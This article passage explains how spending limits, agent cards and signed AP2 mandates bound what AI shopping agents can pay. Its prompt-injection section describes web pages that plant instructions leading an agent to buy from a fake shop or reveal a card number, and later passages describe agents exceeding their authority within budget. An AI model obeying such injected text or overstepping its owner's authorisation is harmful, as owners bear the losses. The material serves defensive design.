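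InfoQ also asks what happens when an agent makes several payments at once, which Cloudflare has not explained. If a Virtual Wallet checks them all before it records any, it has the same fault as Khan's Python agents without a lock. With $0.50 left of a $10.00 allowance, twenty simultaneous payments of $0.50 would bring total spending to $19.50. Cloudflare could prevent this by checking and reserving each payment in one step. If each Virtual Wallet held its own coins on the blockchain, the token's contract would also stop payments once the balance ran out, even if Cloudflare's check failed.

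## Payment cards and signed mandates for AI agents

Nearly every online shop accepts cards, while few shops accept stablecoins. The issuer, the bank or company that provides the card, must also approve each payment and can refuse it regardless of what the agent attempts.

Mercury provides accounts and cards to US businesses. In August 2026 it launched a virtual card (a card number without a plastic card) for agents. According to Mercury's *Agent cards*, a person creates the card in Mercury's app and sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit. The agent can then fetch the number, expiry date and security code through Mercury's programming interface and enter them on any website that takes Mastercard.

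The agent can't raise the limit, unfreeze the card or create another agent card. It can create ordinary virtual cards through the same interface, but it can't use them because it can't read their numbers. If a business gives an agent two cards with monthly limits of $500 and $200, the agent can get approval for at most $700 a month. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026), the business can also choose which merchants and spending categories to allow, and Mercury declines everything else.

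### Buying toner for $120

Suppose an agent buys office supplies with a card that has a $500 monthly limit and works only at office-supply shops. The agent has spent $340 this month and now needs to buy $120 worth of toner.

1. The agent fetches the card details and enters them on the shop's payment page.
2. The shop's payment processor sends the issuer a request through Mastercard's network, with the amount, the shop's name and its merchant category code, a four-digit number for the type of business.
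3. The issuer checks that the card is active and has not expired, that the category is allowed, and that 340 + 120 ≤ 500.
4. If every check succeeds, the issuer approves the payment and puts a hold on $120. Otherwise it declines, and the shop gets nothing.
5. The shop sends the toner and submits its final charge, often a day or more later. The charge then replaces the hold.

The hold reserves the $120 before the shop collects it. If the agent tries to buy a $60 lamp the same evening, the issuer declines the purchase because $460 + $60 is more than $500.

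Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a guide for companies that issue their own cards, describes similar controls. In its example, a travel agent's card works only at airlines and hotels, and the company can limit each transaction or the total over a period. But a category code identifies the type of shop, not the goods bought there. If the office-supply shop also sells gift cards, the agent can spend its remaining $40 on those.

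### Final charges above the approved amount

A reservation guarantees a limit only if the reserved amount is the highest possible cost. With cards it is sometimes an estimate:

- A restaurant or delivery service may get approval for the bill and add the tip afterwards.
- A fuel pump requests approval before the driver fills the tank, in some cases for only $1.
- The exchange rate for a purchase in another currency may change between the approval and the final charge.

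Suppose the agent's card has $80 left of its $500 monthly limit and the agent orders lunch for $80. The issuer approves the order, the restaurant adds a $16 tip, and the month's total comes to $516. Mercury promises that an agent can never spend above its limit, but a check at approval can't include a tip added later.

If final charges exceed their approved amounts by at most a fraction t, a card with a limit of L can end up with total charges of

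(1 + t) × L

For t = 20%, an owner who needs to stay within $500 should set the card's limit at about $416.

An agent that signs up for a $1 trial subscription may commit its owner to $30 a month from then on. The issuer normally has to approve each renewal, so the monthly limit still applies, but the renewals can use up part of that limit every month until somebody cancels.

### What the user signs and what the agent signs

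An issuer can check the size of a payment, but it doesn't know what the card's owner wanted to buy. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, supplies that information in signed mandates. It works with cards and x402. The AP2 roadmap limited the first version to purchases made with the user present. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards.

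The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate describes the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the merchant's payment processor and to the credential provider (a digital wallet, for example), which holds the user's payment details.

A closed mandate authorises one specific purchase, while an open mandate only states conditions that a purchase must meet. A user who is present signs the closed mandates. If the user will be away, they sign open mandates beforehand, and the agent signs closed ones when it finds a suitable purchase. Each open mandate contains the agent's public key, so only that agent can use it.

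The user approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls without a language model. This prevents a faulty model from displaying a limit of $120 while the user signs one of $1,200. AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key once the user has approved. The merchant and the credential provider then have to trust that the agent's provider obtained the user's approval.

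### Shoes under $120, bought overnight

Suppose Maya wants a particular running shoe in black or blue, from either of two shops, for less than $120 including shipping. She asks her agent to watch the prices while she sleeps. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists the product numbers of both colours in her size, a quantity of one, and the two shops. The payment mandate names the same shops, refers to the checkout mandate, and sets the price ceiling in the format given in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*:

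```
{ "type": "payment.amount_range",
  "currency": "USD",
  "max": 11999 }
```

The maximum is inclusive and in cents, so 11999 means "under $120". Both mandates expire at 8 a.m. Maya reads them on the trusted surface and approves them with her fingerprint.

At three in the morning, one of the shops lowers the price of the blue pair to $109, plus $6 for shipping.

1. The shop signs a checkout for one blue pair at a total of $115.
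2. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for 11,500 cents. Both contain a hash of the shop's checkout, a code computed from its contents, which ties them to this purchase.
3. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider. The provider checks the signatures, the shop, and that 11,500 ≤ 11,999, and then issues a payment token for this purchase.
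4. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks the product, the quantity, and that the checkout is the one it signed.
5. The payment processor checks the payment mandates and processes the payment. The agent receives a signed receipt from the shop and another from the processor.

If shipping had cost $12, the total would have been $121, and the credential provider would have refused because the ceiling applies to the whole payment.

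A mistake about units could make the ceiling ineffective. AP2 defines the maximum in whole cents, but the documentation's example of this condition sets it to 100.50. The example for a separate condition, a running budget, is 1000.00, which looks like dollars. If a developer assumed cents there too and wrote 12000 for $120, a credential provider could read it as $12,000. Khan's examples of budgets in Rust contained the same kind of error. Checking the signature wouldn't catch the mistake, because it only confirms that nobody has changed the number since it was signed.

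### Which conditions can stop the payment

| Condition | Who checks it before payment |
|---|---|
| Price under $120 | The credential provider (required) |
| One of the two shops | The credential provider and the shop (required) |
| The right shoe, one pair | The shop (required) |
| No second purchase | The agent's own software (required), and the credential provider if it chooses |
| Good for marathon training | Nobody |

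The credential provider can enforce the price ceiling by refusing to release a payment token. The description of the goods is less secure, because the only party required to check it is the shop, which wants to make the sale. A dishonest shop could skip the check and charge Maya $115 for sandals. The credential provider would not notice, because the payment mandate contains only a hash of the checkout to protect her privacy.

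The mandates would then serve as evidence. Maya's signed list contains two product numbers, the shop's signed checkout contains a third, and the hashes prove that the list and the checkout belong to the same payment. AP2 leaves others to decide how to resolve the dispute.

The ceiling also limits the price of each purchase but not the number of purchases. AP2 therefore forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. If the agent broke this rule, it could buy one pair from each shop and spend almost $240. The credential provider may reject the second purchase, but the specification doesn't require it to. This is a weak point because AP2 is designed on the assumption that any agent could be an attacker. It would be safer to require the credential provider to accept each single-purchase mandate only once.

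AP2 meters repeated purchases with a budget condition, under which the new payment plus all earlier ones on the same mandate must not exceed the maximum. This requires a running total, which not every implementation keeps. Farigate's *What your agent platform must present for the gate to verify*, the documentation of a small vendor's mandate checker, says the product records running budgets as evidence but doesn't yet enforce them. With this product alone, a $1,000 budget would help Maya dispute an overspend afterwards, but it wouldn't stop the payment.

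### What a manipulated agent could spend

Strangers may put instructions for a shopping agent in the web pages it reads, an attack called prompt injection. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent this, but they argue that the checks on closed mandates keep the worst-case loss "strictly bounded" even if an attack succeeds. They base this claim on the design, not on test results, and it depends on both the single-use rule and the price ceiling.

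An attacker could use a web page to persuade an agent to buy worthless goods from a fake shop. How much the attacker could take depends on the payment arrangement.

- With an unused Mercury card that has a limit of $500 a month and no restriction on merchants, the fake shop can charge $500, and another $500 next month if nobody has frozen the card.
- With Maya's mandates, the fake shop gets nothing, because the credential provider finds that it isn't on her list. If she had not listed any shops or products, it could charge up to $119.99 for each purchase that the credential provider accepted.
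- With a one-time card, the loss is limited to a single payment. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a wallet that issues such a card after the user has approved the agent's request.

The attacker might also ask the agent for the card number. Mercury warns that once an agent has fetched the card details, their safety depends on the agent and its model provider. A thief with the number can use the card without the agent, up to the same limit.

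### Walmart's profiles and the banks' blocks

A shop can also limit an agent's spending. On 21 October 2026, Walmart announced Agent Profiles (Walmart, *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*, 2026; Rijo, *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*, 2026). Each agent gets its own profile within a customer's account instead of using the customer's login. The customer either approves every purchase or sets a spending limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. The agent never receives the customer's card number, and its purchases appear separately from the customer's own. Walmart planned to launch the profiles within a month.

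Rijo points out that Walmart has not said whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month. An agent that places ten orders in a month could spend $1,000 under a limit of $100 per order, but only $100 under a monthly limit. The limit covers only purchases from Walmart. Amazon, by contrast, blocks other companies' agents, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026).

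Large US banks have also restricted agents. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the biggest now turn away agents that log in as the customer. The banks let outside agents see account information but not move money on their own. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) names JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley. According to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*, the banks had found agents inside customer accounts, some attempting transactions.

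This limit on kind seems reasonable for a bank login, because a password doesn't limit spending, and an agent that has it can try to pay out anything the customer could. With a card limited to $500, the agent can lose much less.

### Within the limit and still wrong

The main objection to all these limits is that an agent can stay within them and still buy something its owner never authorised. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. An agent that accepts a cheaper offer from another seller exceeds its authority even though it spends less than the limit.

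Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent that plans a family holiday on a budget of $5,000. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the budget and every seller delivers what the agent ordered, but the family can't use the trip.

The objection is correct whatever the value of B. A $5,000 limit ensures only that the mistake costs no more than $5,000. Each of the three main replies helps in some cases.

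One option is to write narrower mandates. This works well for Maya's shoes, because a product number leaves the agent almost no room for judgement. It would also work for the supplier renewal, where the mandate could name the only permitted payee. Narrowing the mandate is harder for the holiday. Wagman wants mandates to include the user's priorities and conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". AP2 allows developers to add new conditions, but each one needs an exact checking procedure, which the specification requires ordinary code to carry out. If the seller supplies the data, a program can check whether a ticket is refundable or a hotel is within a kilometre of the beach, but not whether the hotel is pleasant for children. The family also has to think of each condition in advance.

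Another reply is to ask the user. Stripe's wallet launched with approval for every request, and Wagman reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, also requires it for every purchase. Wagman calls such an agent a "faster checkout button". Requiring approval only above a threshold would interrupt the user less often. But if the threshold is $50 per purchase, an agent can spend $200 without asking by making five purchases of $40. The rule should instead add up the spending since the last approval, u, and require a new approval for a payment a whenever

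u + a > 50

The second $40 purchase would then need approval. Under AP2, a merchant or credential provider can also send a purchase back to the user if it can't tell whether the conditions are met. Companies already use similar checks for people. In a survey that PYMNTS cites, 57% of chief financial officers said they required two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments.

The remaining reply is that some purchases can be refunded. Maya can return shoes, but the flights are nonrefundable. Refunds also come after the payment, so they reduce the final loss but not the amount at risk. Combining the replies would cover more cases. For example, the holiday agent could book refundable hotels by itself and ask before buying anything it couldn't cancel.

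### Who pays for an agent's mistake

If a stranger steals a card number and uses it, established rules determine who bears the loss. Those rules fit an agent's mistake badly, because the owner gave the agent the card and the seller delivered what the agent ordered. No rule currently determines who pays for such a mistake. Wagman lists the parties who might have to: the user who gave a vague instruction, the company whose model misread it, the merchant, the platform that ranked the offers, and the payment provider.

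Some contracts assign responsibility for an agent's card use. Mercury's makes the business responsible, just as it would be for an employee's card use. The business keeps its usual right to dispute a transaction, and theft by an outsider goes through the normal fraud process. It is less clear what happens when an outsider tricks the agent into making a payment, because the agent represents the business but is carrying out the thief's plan.

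Consumers' protection depends partly on how they pay. In the United States, credit and debit cards give them different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference. Beliūnas argues that customers who give an agent their bank password may have to bear the losses under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers. The rule generally doesn't count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave access to the person who made it, unless the customer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. How this applies to software that exceeds its instructions is unsettled.

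At the same conference, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. That would give the companies best able to improve the models a reason to do so. Wagman suggests, more generally, that the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar with chip cards by making the party that had not adopted the chip pay for certain kinds of fraud.

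Either rule would need evidence of what the instructions were. Otherwise a customer who regretted a purchase could blame the agent, and a provider could blame the customer's wording. If the shop sends Maya sandals, her signed mandate proves what she authorised. A mandate that said only "a family holiday, at most $5,000" would not resolve a dispute over whether the agent booked the wrong weekend.
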